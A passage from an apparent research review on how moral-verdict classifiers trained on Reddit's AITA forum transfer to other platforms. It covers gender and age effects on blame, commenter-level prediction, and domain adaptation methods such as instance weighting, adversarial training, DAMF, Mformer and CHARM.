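Botzer and colleagues applied their AITA classifier to ten subreddits, including r/relationships. Cannon and colleagues compared r/relationships with AITA using the top posts from a single month, 977 from r/relationships and 989 from AITA.

| | AITA | r/relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the official label | Gives the verdict | Gives the topic |
| Average words per post | 462 | 516 |
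| Average comments per post | 540 | 34 |
| Average score per post | 4,430 | 87 |
| Posts with the poster's age or gender | 64% | 90% |

Some of these differences follow from the rules. r/relationships requires posters to give everyone's age and gender, state the length of the relationship, and end with a summary. AITA requires none of this, although its posters often give the ages and genders of the other people in the story.

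The stories on the two subreddits also differ. The nouns that stood out in AITA titles were mostly for family members, such as "mother", "sister" and "husband", while those in r/relationships titles included "boyfriend", "girlfriend" and "partner". Verbs that describe what somebody did, like "tell", "refuse" and "give", were more common in AITA titles, while "feel" and "know" were more common in r/relationships titles. A classifier trained on AITA therefore learns from many stories about people refusing things to their relatives, but fewer about people wondering what a partner feels.

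These differences are in the mix of stories. Cannon and colleagues did not collect comments, and r/relationships has no official verdicts, so their data can't show whether r/relationships members would judge an AITA story differently.

Blame is also harder to identify in replies that give advice. Someone on r/relationships who writes "talk to her before you decide anything" may have no view on who was at fault. On AITA, the same sentence would normally follow a verdict tag. Anyone labelling replies from r/relationships would have to decide whether advice to apologise implies blame, and will find much more blame if they decide it does.

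A verdict is also less reliable when fewer people comment. Suppose 60% of the members of both a small forum and a large one would clear a particular poster. If 21 randomly chosen members of the small forum gave verdicts, there would be a 17% chance that most of them would blame the poster. With 201 members of the large forum, the chance would be about 0.2%. The two forums would therefore appear to disagree on some stories even if their members had the same views.

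A cleaner comparison would use forums that ask the same question as AITA, such as its Reddit offshoot r/AITAH or the "Am I being unreasonable?" board on Mumsnet, a British website for parents. If someone posts the same story to two of these forums, comparing the verdicts measures concept shift directly. No published study appears to have done this systematically. The comparison would need some care, because people may rewrite a story after a hostile reception, and commenters on the second forum may have read the first thread.

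### Which differences change the verdict on the same text?

Anything that changes a community's response to a story, including its rules and voting, changes the correct label for a post classifier. A comment classifier's labels don't depend on how the commenter reached a view, so "You were wrong to do that" expresses blame even if the commenter copied that view from the top comment.

| What differs between the communities | Effect on a post classifier | Effect on a comment classifier |
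|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that the rules admit | Different mix of stories | Different subjects and share of blame |
| Method of turning votes into a label | Concept shift | None, if each comment has its own label |
| Visibility of the majority's opinion | Concept shift on close cases | Mostly a different share of blame |
| Members' moral standards | Concept shift | Mostly a different share of blame |
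| Whether replies must give a verdict | Little direct effect | Many comments that judge nobody |
| Asking for advice instead of a verdict | No verdict to predict | Different wording, and concept shift where advice only hints at blame |

The entries for comment classifiers assume that people express blame in similar words on both sites. Where they don't, a classifier's error rates will also change.

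Researchers can avoid the concept shift that comes from counting votes by training a post classifier on the share of commenters who blamed the poster, rather than on the official label. The 18-hour deadline and the choice between the top comment and the summed votes then no longer matter. The influence of the visible majority is harder to remove because it has already affected some of the comments researchers would count.

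## Do verdicts depend on who posts and who judges?

Two forums with the same rules can still reach different verdicts because different people use them. Different posters bring different stories, which is covariate shift if readers would still judge any given story the same way. Different judges may reach a different verdict on the same story, which is concept shift for a post classifier. On AITA, researchers have mostly studied these differences through gender and age, which many posters give in shorthand such as "F26".

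### Men's posts attract more blame

For a master's thesis, *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online*, De Candia (2021) collected AITA posts from 2014 to 2019 and searched for these tags near words like "I" and "my". About 8% of the posts contained them, and just over 10,000 of those also had verdicts in the comments. The thesis's regression implies that 32% of the verdicts on an average man's post blamed him, compared with 24% on a woman's.

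*Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, starts with 250,770 posts from 2014 to 2020. Only 33,421 of them had both a clear verdict and a poster of known gender, and women wrote 65% of those. Men's odds of an at-fault verdict were 2.21 times women's, which corresponds to at-fault verdicts on about 31% of men's posts and 17% of women's.

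The second gap is nearly twice as wide, probably partly because the researchers labelled the posts differently. De Candia averaged the comments, while Betti and colleagues gave each post the single verdict with the most votes. If 55% of commenters blame one poster and 45% blame another, the averages differ by only 10 points, but the two posters get opposite verdicts.

Other researchers, including Botzer and colleagues on two relationship forums, found a gap in the same direction. In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh studied 32,696 AITA posts from July 2020 to July 2021 and reported that men were more likely to be blamed, both as posters and as the other party in the story. Commenters in all these studies could read the whole post, so they may have been reacting to what the men did.

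### Does the poster's age matter?

The evidence on age is much weaker and partly contradictory. Betti and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by De Candia and colleagues among studies in which readers judged older posters more harshly. In De Candia's 2021 thesis, the abstract lists older posters among those who receive harsher judgments, but according to the conclusion they are less likely to receive a negative one.

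The thesis's conclusion about age is based on a misread table. Posters aged 27 to 70 received a smaller share of NTA verdicts than those under 18. The thesis describes this as a lower chance of a negative judgment, but an NTA verdict clears the poster.

However, correcting the mistake doesn't show that readers are harsher on older posters. The oldest group also had smaller shares of ESH and NAH verdicts, and its share of YTA verdicts barely changed. The four shares on any post add up to 100%, so they can't all stay level or fall.

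They seem to do so because De Candia compared only posts that had received at least one verdict of the kind in question. A single ESH comment makes up 20% of a thread with five verdicts but only 1% of a thread with 100. So if older posters attracted longer threads, most of their shares would look smaller even if readers treated all ages alike.

Botzer and colleagues found only a tiny effect of age. Xi and Singh report that posters aged 15 to 45 attract more bias than others, but that range covers nearly everyone on the forum. Neither result is reliable enough to justify correcting a classifier for the age of a platform's users.

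### Comparing men and women who tell similar stories

Readers may be harsher on men, or men may post about worse behaviour. To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues paired stories by men with similar stories by women:

1. They trained a BERT model to estimate from a story how likely its author was to be a man. During training, they swapped gendered words such as "wife" and "husband" half the time, so that the model would rely on the situation instead.
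2. A second network converted each story into a list of numbers, with similar lists for stories of similar meaning.
3. They paired a man's story with a woman's only if the two were close on both measures, had the same broad topic and came from authors no more than five years apart in age.
4. They compared the two verdicts in each pair and averaged the differences.

With a fairly loose limit on how much paired stories could differ, this produced 699 pairs. Men received at-fault verdicts 6 percentage points more often than the women they were paired with (95% confidence interval: 2 to 10 points), compared with 14 points in the full data. With stricter limits, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

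Five raters then read 100 of the 699 pairs and judged 63 similar. In those 63 pairs, men received 3 points more blame, a difference that chance could explain. In the other 37 pairs, the difference was 30 points. Betti and colleagues concluded that the remaining gap came from poor matches and that a poster's gender has no direct effect on the verdict.

The hand-checked pairs are too few to establish this. The confidence interval for the 63 similar pairs runs from −10 to +16 points, so it includes a difference as large as the 14-point gap that the study set out to explain. The hand-checked sample also looks unusual, because the average difference across its two groups is 13 points, about twice the figure for all 699 pairs.

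A rough calculation from the larger set supports their explanation better. If 37% of the 699 pairs were poor matches with the usual 14-point gap, and the well-matched pairs had no gap, the average difference would be about 5 points, close to the 6 that they found. This is consistent with no bias, but also with a bias of a few points.

The raters also noticed that men had caused more of the events in their own stories. This supports the idea that men post about more doubtful behaviour. Betti and colleagues suggest that women more often come to the forum for support.

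The null result comes from 699 pairs that include only 6% of the men's posts, so the study can't show how readers would have judged a woman who told one of the other stories. In the "friendship and relationships" category, men still received more blame than women with similar stories, while the larger "family" category showed no clear difference. Someone who wants to use a classifier on dating forums therefore can't assume that gender is irrelevant there.

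### How a gap can exist without biased readers

The raw gap and the matched result are compatible if men and women post different kinds of stories. In this invented example, readers treat both genders identically:

| Type of story | Readers blame the poster | Share of women's posts | Share of men's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody wronged the poster | 10% | 77% | 30% |
| The poster did something doubtful | 40% | 23% | 70% |
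| All posts | – | 17% blamed | 31% blamed |

The bottom row reproduces the gap in Betti and colleagues' data, but comparing men and women with the same type of story would show no difference.

A classifier trained on these stories could learn to recognise doubtful behaviour or to associate phrases like "my girlfriend" and "M27" with blame. Either would help on AITA, where gender and behaviour are correlated, so the test score alone wouldn't show which it had learned.

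Suppose that on another platform, such as a support forum, 77% of the men's stories are about being wronged. If its members judge as AITA does, they will blame 17% of the male posters. A classifier that recognises the behaviour will predict blame for about 17% of them, while one that relies entirely on gender will still predict it for 31%. Real classifiers probably fall in between. Swapping the genders in a set of AITA stories and checking how often the predictions change would show how much a classifier relies on gender.

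The subject of a story can matter more than gender, but small samples can be misleading. De Candia sorted 200 divisive posts by hand and found that 13% of the verdicts on romantic relationships blamed the poster, compared with 43% on politics, racism and gender issues. However, more than a third of the 5,255 relationship verdicts came from a single thread, where about 95% cleared the poster.

A far larger sample suggests the opposite. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, used a language model to sort 36,163 posts. Other things being equal, commenters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to clear the poster in stories about romance than in stories about strangers or society.

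### Are commenters kinder to people like themselves?

Betti and colleagues' analysis assumes that the same mix of people judges every story. Hou and colleagues tested whether verdicts depend on the relationship between judge and poster. Commenters rarely give their age or gender when judging, but some have given them in stories they posted themselves. Hou and colleagues linked these stories to the same people's comments, which gave them 126,716 comments by 18,111 people, written between 2018 and 2022 in response to full stories.

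The researchers then estimated how much a shared gender or similar age changed the chance that a commenter would clear the poster. They controlled for both people's gender and age, the story's topic, length and score, and lasting differences between individual posts and commenters.

| Commenter's similarity to the poster | Change in the chance of clearing the poster |
|---|---|
| Same gender | +3.2 points |
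| Same gender, when the other party's gender differs from the poster's | +5.4 points |
| Same gender, when the other party also has that gender | −0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Closer in age by a factor of 1.5 | +1.0 point |
| Closer in age by a factor of 1.5, when the poster and the other party are far apart in age | +1.5 points |

The second and third rows suggest that commenters take sides by gender. Female commenters are more likely than male commenters to clear a woman of blame when she is arguing with her fiancé, but not when she is arguing with her sister.

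The age effect depends on the ratio between the commenter's and poster's ages. Ages 20 and 45 are two 1.5-fold steps apart (20 to 30, then 30 to 45), so by the average estimate, a 20-year-old would be about two percentage points less likely to clear a 45-year-old than to clear someone their own age. The effect was weaker among older commenters, and for 38-year-olds it could have been due to chance.

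These are correlations, and people choose which posts to answer, so some women may comment on a woman's story because they already sympathise with her. That would make shared gender look more influential than it is. The commenters may also be unusual, since all of them had disclosed their age and gender in an AITA post.

Even so, the results can be used to estimate how much a forum's gender mix matters. Women wrote 81% of the comments in this dataset, so women's posts were more often judged by someone of the poster's own gender. Even if everyone told equally blameworthy stories, women posters would have an advantage of (0.81 − 0.19) × 3.2, or about two points. On a forum where 63% of the judges were men, men would instead have an advantage of 0.8 points.

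Moving from the first forum to the second would therefore change the gap between men and women by almost three points. That could distort a study of gender differences, but it would rarely reverse the verdict on a story. If 60% of commenters on the first forum cleared a woman in a dispute with a man, about 58% would do so on the second. This estimate leaves out any overall difference in harshness between male and female commenters.

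Shared identity also affects the wording that a comment classifier reads. Hou and colleagues used a language model to detect comments that expressed warmth or concern, which were 2.4 points more common when the commenter and poster had the same gender. Comments that blamed the poster generally expressed less warmth or concern. A classifier could therefore learn to treat warmth as a sign that the commenter is clearing the poster, and it would then misread a kind comment that still finds fault.

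### How much does it help to know the commenter?

Gender and age explain only a little of the difference between judges. Plepi and colleagues instead used people's earlier comments to predict the verdict each person would give on a particular post. The commenters could read the full story, but the models in the main tests saw only its title and information about the commenter.

The researchers split their 210,000 verdicts into training and test data in three ways. In a random split, the same stories and commenters could appear in both sets. Of the other two splits, one tested the model only on commenters it hadn't seen in training, and the other only on stories it hadn't seen. The table compares a model that used a summary of each commenter's earlier comments with one that had only an ID for each commenter.

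| Test data | Earlier comments: accuracy | Earlier comments: macro-F1 | ID only: accuracy | ID only: macro-F1 | Always "not at fault": accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 86.1% | 0.83 | 85.1% | 0.82 | 70% |
| New commenters | 86.0% | 0.83 | 84.3% | 0.81 | 70% |
| New stories | 66.5% | 0.56 | 66.7% | 0.55 | 71% |

Accuracy for new commenters was 84.3% even when the model was given only an ID to represent each commenter. Those IDs never appeared in training, so they carried no information about the person. But the training data included other people's verdicts on the same stories, so the model could recognise a title and repeat the usual verdict. Adding information about the new commenters raised accuracy by only about two points.

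On new stories, every method was less accurate than always answering "not at fault", although macro-F1 shows that the models had learned something. Of the three tests, this one is the closest to using a model on another platform, where the stories would also be new. It is still easier than that because the commenters already appear in the training data.

Plepi and colleagues suggest that personal information helps more with conflicts between relatives than with those between co-workers or strangers. On new stories, macro-F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.68 for family conflicts and from 0.59 to 0.62 for distant relationships. But the difference is nearly the same for the ID-only model, and the comparison doesn't include a model without personal information, so family stories may just be easier to predict.

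De Candia tried to predict verdicts without using the story. The model was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), and its inputs were the poster's age and gender and which of 1,000 subreddits the commenter had posted in. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.50 for guessing. De Candia concludes in the thesis that a person's Reddit history is a good basis for predicting their judgments.

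Memorisation could account for much of this result. De Candia apparently split the comments at random, so the same people would have been in both the training and test data. A list of 1,000 subreddits can nearly identify a person. When De Candia kept only the ten most informative features, balanced accuracy fell to 0.56. Logistic regression, a simpler method that is worse at memorising individuals, scored 0.52 with the full list on a smaller sample.

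Plepi and colleagues also tested comment classifiers, which read what the commenter wrote. Their results show how much Judge-BERT gains from training on other comments about the same story, which Botzer and colleagues' preprint does not establish. On Plepi and colleagues' own collection, Judge-BERT was 89.2% accurate with a random split, almost exactly the published figure. Its accuracy fell to 84.6% with new commenters and 78.4% with new stories, where always answering "not at fault" would score 71%.

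Nearly 11 points of Judge-BERT's accuracy therefore depended on the same stories appearing in its training data. On another site, the most to expect is 78%, before accounting for differences between the platforms. A newer model that also used the post's title was more accurate, but its accuracy also fell on new stories, from 91.7% to 83.0%.

### Would people outside the community agree?

AITA's judges are unrepresentative of the public. In a survey of its subscribers reported by Vice, 63% of respondents were female, 77% were between 18 and 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or older. Over 80% were white, and over 68% lived in North America. Vice contrasted them with people who traditionally judge others, such as British magistrates, more than 80% of whom were over 50.

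The forum also differs from Reddit as a whole in its gender balance. De Candia cites 2021 figures in which 63% of Reddit's users were men, whereas women outnumbered men in the AITA survey. The people who answer AITA posts aren't necessarily representative of the public, even though 22% of Americans visit Reddit, according to a 2024 source cited in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*.

The gender mix of posters may also have changed over time. Women wrote 54% of the posts with a known gender in De Candia's data, which end in 2019, and 65% in Betti and colleagues' data, which end in 2020. In Hou and colleagues' data up to 2022, women made up 69% of the users who disclosed their gender. The three teams identified gender in different ways, and the last figure counts people instead of posts, so some of the increase may not be real. If the increase is real, then even on AITA, later posts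 come from a noticeably different group of people than the one an older classifier learned from.

There is limited direct evidence of how outsiders judge AITA's stories. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study agreed with AITA's majority somewhat less often than its own commenters do, but the researchers had mostly chosen divisive stories.

Yudkin and colleagues' 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* could help researchers find patterns in such disagreements. According to the science magazine Nautilus, they used AITA to sort everyday moral dilemmas into 29 types under six themes, including honesty, fairness and obligations to people one is close to. Researchers could give outsiders stories of each type and see where their verdicts differ from AITA's.

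Judgments about obligations to relatives are likely to differ between societies. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may be less representative of societies that put more weight on social harmony and duty to one's parents. AITA's many stories about people refusing things to their relatives could get quite different verdicts in those societies, and a post classifier trained on the forum would have no way to account for the difference.

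Such a comparison would be useful only if outsiders judged the full stories. A short summary can leave out the detail that decides who was at fault, and a general rule omits the conflict. For example, most people might accept that "it's rude to shut the door on someone" and still side with the poster who shut it on an insurance salesperson. Agreement between outsiders and AITA on the rule would therefore be weak evidence that they agreed on the verdict.

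## Which training methods reduce the loss?

Researchers have tried several training methods to reduce the accuracy a classifier loses on unfamiliar text. Some need labelled examples of that text, while others need only unlabelled ones. All the measured gains are in classifying moral foundations, and no published study appears to have tried these methods on verdicts across platforms.

### Adding labelled texts from the target

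In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) treated each of the seven topics in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) in turn as new. They trained BERT in four ways: on the other six topics, on the new topic alone, on the six and then on the new one, and on all seven at once. When training included the new topic, they used 90% of its tweets and tested on the rest. The scores are averages over the seven topics. Micro-F1 gives more weight to common labels, while macro-F1 weights all labels equally.

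| Training data | New topic: micro-F1 | New topic: macro-F1 | Other six: micro-F1 | Other six: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other six topics | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| New topic alone | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Other six, then new topic | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| All seven at once | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Always "non-moral" | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

A model trained without any data from the new topic did much better on average than always giving the same answer, but not on every topic. On the hate speech tweets, its micro-F1 was 0.84, while always answering "non-moral" would have scored 0.92. Its mistakes on new topics were also harder to attribute to disagreement among annotators. In 40% of them, no annotator had chosen the model's answer, compared with 20% for a model trained on the topic itself.

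Training on a few labeled tweets from the new topic recovered most of the loss. After BERT was trained on the other six topics, adding 10% of the new topic, about 500 tweets, raised micro-F1 by seven points and macro-F1 by six. It then matched a model trained from scratch on 90% of the topic.

Further training on a new topic also causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which changes to the network's weights erase some of what it learned before. Macro-F1 on the other six topics fell most, from 0.66 to 0.42, after training on the hate speech tweets, nearly all of which are non-moral. Training on only 500 tweets still lowered macro-F1 by seven points on average.

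Forgetting only matters if the classifier will still be used on the old platform, for example to compare it with the new one, because the adapted classifier would miss more there. Training on all the data at once avoided the problem here, but researchers can only do this if they still have the source texts.

### Counting similar examples more

*Instance weighting* is the usual correction for covariate shift: source examples count more in training if they resemble the target's texts. Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, applied this to the same seven Twitter topics:

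1. An encoder, either BERT or an older recurrent network, turns each tweet into a list of numbers.
2. A weighting network learns to estimate the probability that a tweet comes from the target topic.
3. A second network learns the moral labels from the source tweets. Its error on each tweet is multiplied by that tweet's probability, so mistakes on target-like tweets cost more.
4. Both networks continue training together, which keeps updating the weights.

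Weighting by probability is milder than the exact correction for covariate shift, which weights by the odds. A tweet with a probability of 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much as one with 0.5, but by the odds it would count nine times as much. Milder weights correct less of the difference, but they limit the damage when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

Huang and colleagues report improvements of up to 12.1%. That figure averages over both encoders and includes a comparison with models trained only on the target topic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The gains are smaller when the same model is compared with and without the weights. Averaged over the seven topics, F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.77 for BERT and from 0.68 to 0.73 for the recurrent network. BERT's largest F1 gain on a single topic was 0.036, on the Black Lives Matter tweets.

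The method also used labels from the target topic, because the researchers tuned each model on 20% of that topic's tweets, or roughly 700 to 1,000. Someone with that many labels might do better to train on them, as Liscio and colleagues did.

The researchers assumed that topics with similar language would also have similar moral values. Their test didn't support this, finding a correlation of 0.17, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Weighting doesn't strictly require this assumption, but it does require that a given text would get the same label in both places.

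### Hiding the platform from the classifier

Unlike instance weighting, which uses the differences between platforms, *domain-adversarial training* is meant to remove them. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network with three parts. An encoder turns each text into numbers, a label classifier predicts the label from those numbers, and a domain classifier predicts which platform the text came from. Labelled source texts go through both classifiers, while unlabelled target texts go only through the domain classifier.

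The domain classifier learns to identify the platform as well as it can. Meanwhile, training adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the numbers it produces give the platform away less. The combined loss is

E = label loss − λ × domain loss

Training adjusts the encoder and label classifier to minimize E, and the domain classifier to maximize it. λ sets the weight of hiding the platform relative to predicting the label.

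Suppose that λ is 1 and one encoding gives a label loss of 0.30, but the domain classifier assigns a 90% probability to the right platform. The domain loss is then −ln(0.9), or 0.11, and E is 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. A second encoding has a slightly higher label loss of 0.35, but the domain classifier does no better than chance and assigns 50% to each platform. The domain loss is then −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and E is 0.35 − 0.69 = −0.34. Training favours the second encoding because its E is lower.

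This could help a comment classifier. A comment containing "you both suck" probably came from AITA, so the encoder would learn to ignore that phrase. It could keep "You were wrong to do that", which could come from any platform.

### Why hiding the platform can backfire

Even when a text's platform can't be identified from the encoder's output, the classifier may label the text incorrectly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which every text is a single number. Source texts lie between −1 and 0 and have the label if they are above −0.5. Target texts lie between 1 and 2 and have the label if they are below 1.5. A simple rule that assigns the label to numbers between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct for every text on both platforms.

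If the encoder adds 1 to every source text's value and subtracts 1 from every target text's, both sets lie between 0 and 1, and nothing distinguishes the platforms. But the label applies to the upper half of the source texts and the lower half of the target texts, so any rule that classifies every source text correctly misclassifies every target text.

Even a better encoder causes errors if the label is more common on one platform. Suppose that 36% of comments on AITA blame someone and 5% do on the target. If the encoder aligns the platforms perfectly, so that encoded comments have the same distribution on both, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of comments on each. A classifier that makes no errors on AITA would therefore flag 36% of target comments. Since only 5% of target comments blame someone, at least 31% would get the wrong label. Without adaptation, Judge-BERT would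 mislabel only about 8% of target comments if it kept its AITA error rates, so perfect alignment would be far worse.

Comments on the target platform are less likely to express blame, so the platform carries information about the label. An encoder can't hide the platform completely without distorting that information. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that try to hide it "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ.

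In practice the alignment is only partial, and a small amount can help. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that when Zhao and colleagues moved classifiers between collections of digit images, accuracy on the target collection rose quickly and then fell as training continued. It fell more steeply when the proportions of each label differed more between the collections. Accuracy on the source collection kept rising, so a researcher without target labels would have had no sign of the decline.

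### Adding weights for rare labels

*A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* combines adversarial training with a remedy for uneven labels in a model called DAMF. Its loss is the one above with three changes:

- Two penalties keep the encoder from discarding too much. One limits how far a layer that makes the texts more alike can change them, and the other requires that BERT's original numbers remain recoverable.
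- The adversary stays off for the first 15 of 60 rounds of training, so that the model learns the moral labels first.
- Each label has a weight equal to the number of training texts without it divided by the number with it. If 5% of texts express loyalty, the weight is 95 ÷ 5, so an error on one of them costs 19 times as much.

The researchers used three collections of tweets and one of news articles, none of them from Reddit. These are the F1 scores when a model trained on three collections and was tested on the fourth:

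| Tested on | Word lists | BERT | BERT, easy texts removed | BERT with adversary | DAMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFTC tweets | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Covid-19 tweets | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| News articles | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The "easy texts removed" column shows results for an alternative method, which drops training texts that a very simple classifier already gets right, since the model may learn shortcuts from them.

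DAMF had the best score on every collection, but only about a quarter of its gain over BERT came from the adversary, and the rest came from the label weights. Preniqi and colleagues also gained little from an adversary, about 0.02 on Facebook posts. The DAMF study didn't test the weights without the adversary, so the adversary may add nothing once the weights are in place.

The weights also make the model flag rare labels very freely, because they penalize it heavily for missing one. A DAMF model trained with the weights on Covid-19 tweets and tested on 370 tweets by members of Congress found 35 of the 36 tweets about authority, but it flagged about 290 tweets in total, a precision of 0.12. Its F1 averaged over the labels was 0.33, compared with 0.24 without the weights. Flagging every tweet for every label would have scored 0.28.

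A model like this could help someone find candidate texts to read, but its raw counts would greatly exaggerate how common each moral foundation is. The weights come from the training data, so they don't correct for the label shares on the target platform. The researchers suggest estimating those shares next.

### Training on varied collections

A simpler option is to fine-tune a model on text from multiple sources. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* does this with 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles. Mformer consists of five RoBERTa models, one per moral foundation, trained separately with no adversary and no marker for the source of each text. A single network that predicted all five foundations did considerably worse.

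The researchers report relative gains of 4 to 17% in AUC, a ranking score on which random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Gains of that size would raise an AUC of 0.73 to between 0.76 and 0.85.

However, these gains are over logistic regression, a simpler method, trained on the same texts, so they show that fine-tuning a large network helps, but not how much the variety of the training data contributes. The DAMF experiments address that more directly, with mixed results. Plain BERT scored 0.35 on the MFTC after training on two other collections of tweets, but 0.31 when the researchers added news articles.

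CHARM, the model in *Less Is Moral*, starts from a language model with eight billion parameters and trains small additions equal to 0.56% of its size. The first stage of training uses only 30% of Mformer's three collections, along with 3,245 tweets in four languages. The second stage uses only those 3,245 tweets and adds three signals: the words that annotators highlighted as evidence, labels for hate speech, and scores from a dictionary of words about cooperation.

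The last five rows of the table are collections that neither model saw in training.

| Tested on | Mformer AUC | CHARM AUC | Mformer F1 | CHARM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Everyday social rules | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Rules drawn from chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
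| Short descriptions of wrongdoing | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Instagram comments in Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

CHARM did better than Mformer on all five collections, although the Portuguese comparison is unfair to Mformer, which had trained only on English. On the four English collections, CHARM's average F1 was 0.54, compared with 0.48 for Mformer and 0.41 for a version of CHARM without the three extra signals. None of the four consists of ordinary social media conversation, so they provide little evidence about how well a classifier trained on Reddit would work on Twitter.

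### What happened when CHARM lost a collection

The CHARM researchers also retrained the model several times, leaving out a different training collection each time and testing on the one left out. This test more closely resembles moving a classifier to a new platform. The last column, calculated from the published label shares, shows the score a program would get by flagging every text.

| Collection left out and tested on | AUC with it | AUC without it | F1 with it | F1 without it | F1 from flagging every text |
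|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| News | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Tweets in four languages | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

CHARM ranked tweets, Reddit comments and news barely better than chance when it wasn't trained on those kinds of text. Its F1 on tweets was as high as 0.51 only because moral labels are common in that collection.

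These results are hard to reconcile with CHARM's AUC of 0.87 on debate arguments, which were also absent from its training data. Something besides unfamiliar text may have caused problems in the retraining, because removing the Reddit comments also cut the AUC on tweets from 0.87 to 0.66, even though tweets were still in the training data. Until someone repeats the experiment, CHARM's scores on the five unseen collections are weak evidence that it works on a new platform.

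### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

The CHARM paper argues that the model's AUC stays fairly stable on new data even when its F1 falls. The leave-one-out results contradict this, but the pattern appears elsewhere in the paper's data, where AUC is 0.87 on both tweets and debate arguments while F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.54.

F1 depends on the cut-off above which a classifier flags a text, but AUC doesn't. Suppose four of ten comments are about care and score 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.15. The other six score 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. There are 24 ways to pair a comment about care with one of the other six, and the comment about care has the higher score in 23 of them, so AUC is 0.96. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags nothing and its F1 is zero. With a cut-off of 0.25, it flags three comments, all correctly, and its F1 is 0.86.

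A high AUC with a low F1 suggests that the cut-off is in the wrong place. This may have happened when Naranbat and colleagues tested their Twitter-trained model on Reddit.

F1 also tends to be lower for rare labels, even when the cut-off is well chosen. Moral labels are less common in the debate arguments than in the tweets. A classifier that found 70% of the texts with each label and wrongly flagged 10% of the texts without it would have an average F1 of 0.73 on the tweets and 0.63 on the arguments. Rarity could therefore explain about half of CHARM's drop in F1.

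Resetting the cut-off requires some labelled texts from the target platform but no retraining. The researcher runs the classifier on these texts, calculates F1 at each cut-off and keeps the cut-off with the highest F1. A researcher who cares more about avoiding false alarms can instead choose the lowest cut-off that gives acceptable precision.

The rarer a judgment is, the more comments the researcher needs to label. If 20% of 300 random comments express blame, the researcher has 60 examples, enough to estimate a recall of 60% to within about 12 percentage points. If only 5% do, there are 15 examples and the margin is about 25 points. The researcher also needs separate texts to measure the final accuracy, because accuracy will look slightly too high on the texts used to choose the cut-off.

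The Mformer paper avoided the need for labels on AITA by flagging the 20% of comments that scored highest for each moral foundation. This is a reasonable way to compare comments with one another, but it can't measure how common a foundation is because the share is fixed at 20% in advance.

### Why these methods can't learn different verdicts

A better detector of moral foundations still wouldn't identify who was to blame. The Mformer researchers examined an AITA thread about a man who had invited his atheist friends to his wedding party but not to the religious ceremony. Commenters who cleared him were more likely to appeal to care, and those who blamed him were more likely to appeal to fairness, but each side made both kinds of appeal.

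Researchers could apply the same training methods to verdicts, and some of the gains might carry over to comment classifiers. A post classifier has a further problem if the target community judges the same stories differently. In the earlier example, AITA clears the woman who skipped her brother's wedding, and a forum that puts family first blames her. Instance weighting would make AITA's family stories count more, so the classifier would learn AITA's verdicts on them more thoroughly. Adversarial training would make the two forums' stories look alike to the classifier, so it would give them the same verdicts. A new cut-off could make the classifier harsher on everyone, but couldn't reverse the order of two stories that the forums rank differently.

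In the theory behind adversarial training, the error on the target platform is at most the sum of three quantities: the error on the source platform, the distance between the two platforms' encoded texts, and the lowest total error that any single classifier could have on the two platforms. If AITA and another forum receive the same stories but give opposite verdicts on 30% of them, the third quantity is at least 30 percentage points. A classifier that is always right about AITA will be wrong about 30% of the stories on the other forum, however closely training matches the encoded texts.

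Labels from the target forum can get around this limit, but combining them with AITA's labels would give the classifier contradictory answers for the same story. DAMF attaches a marker to each text to show which collection it came from. A model could use such a marker to learn each forum's verdicts, but it would need labelled stories from both forums to learn how those verdicts differ.

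## Do large language models avoid the problem?

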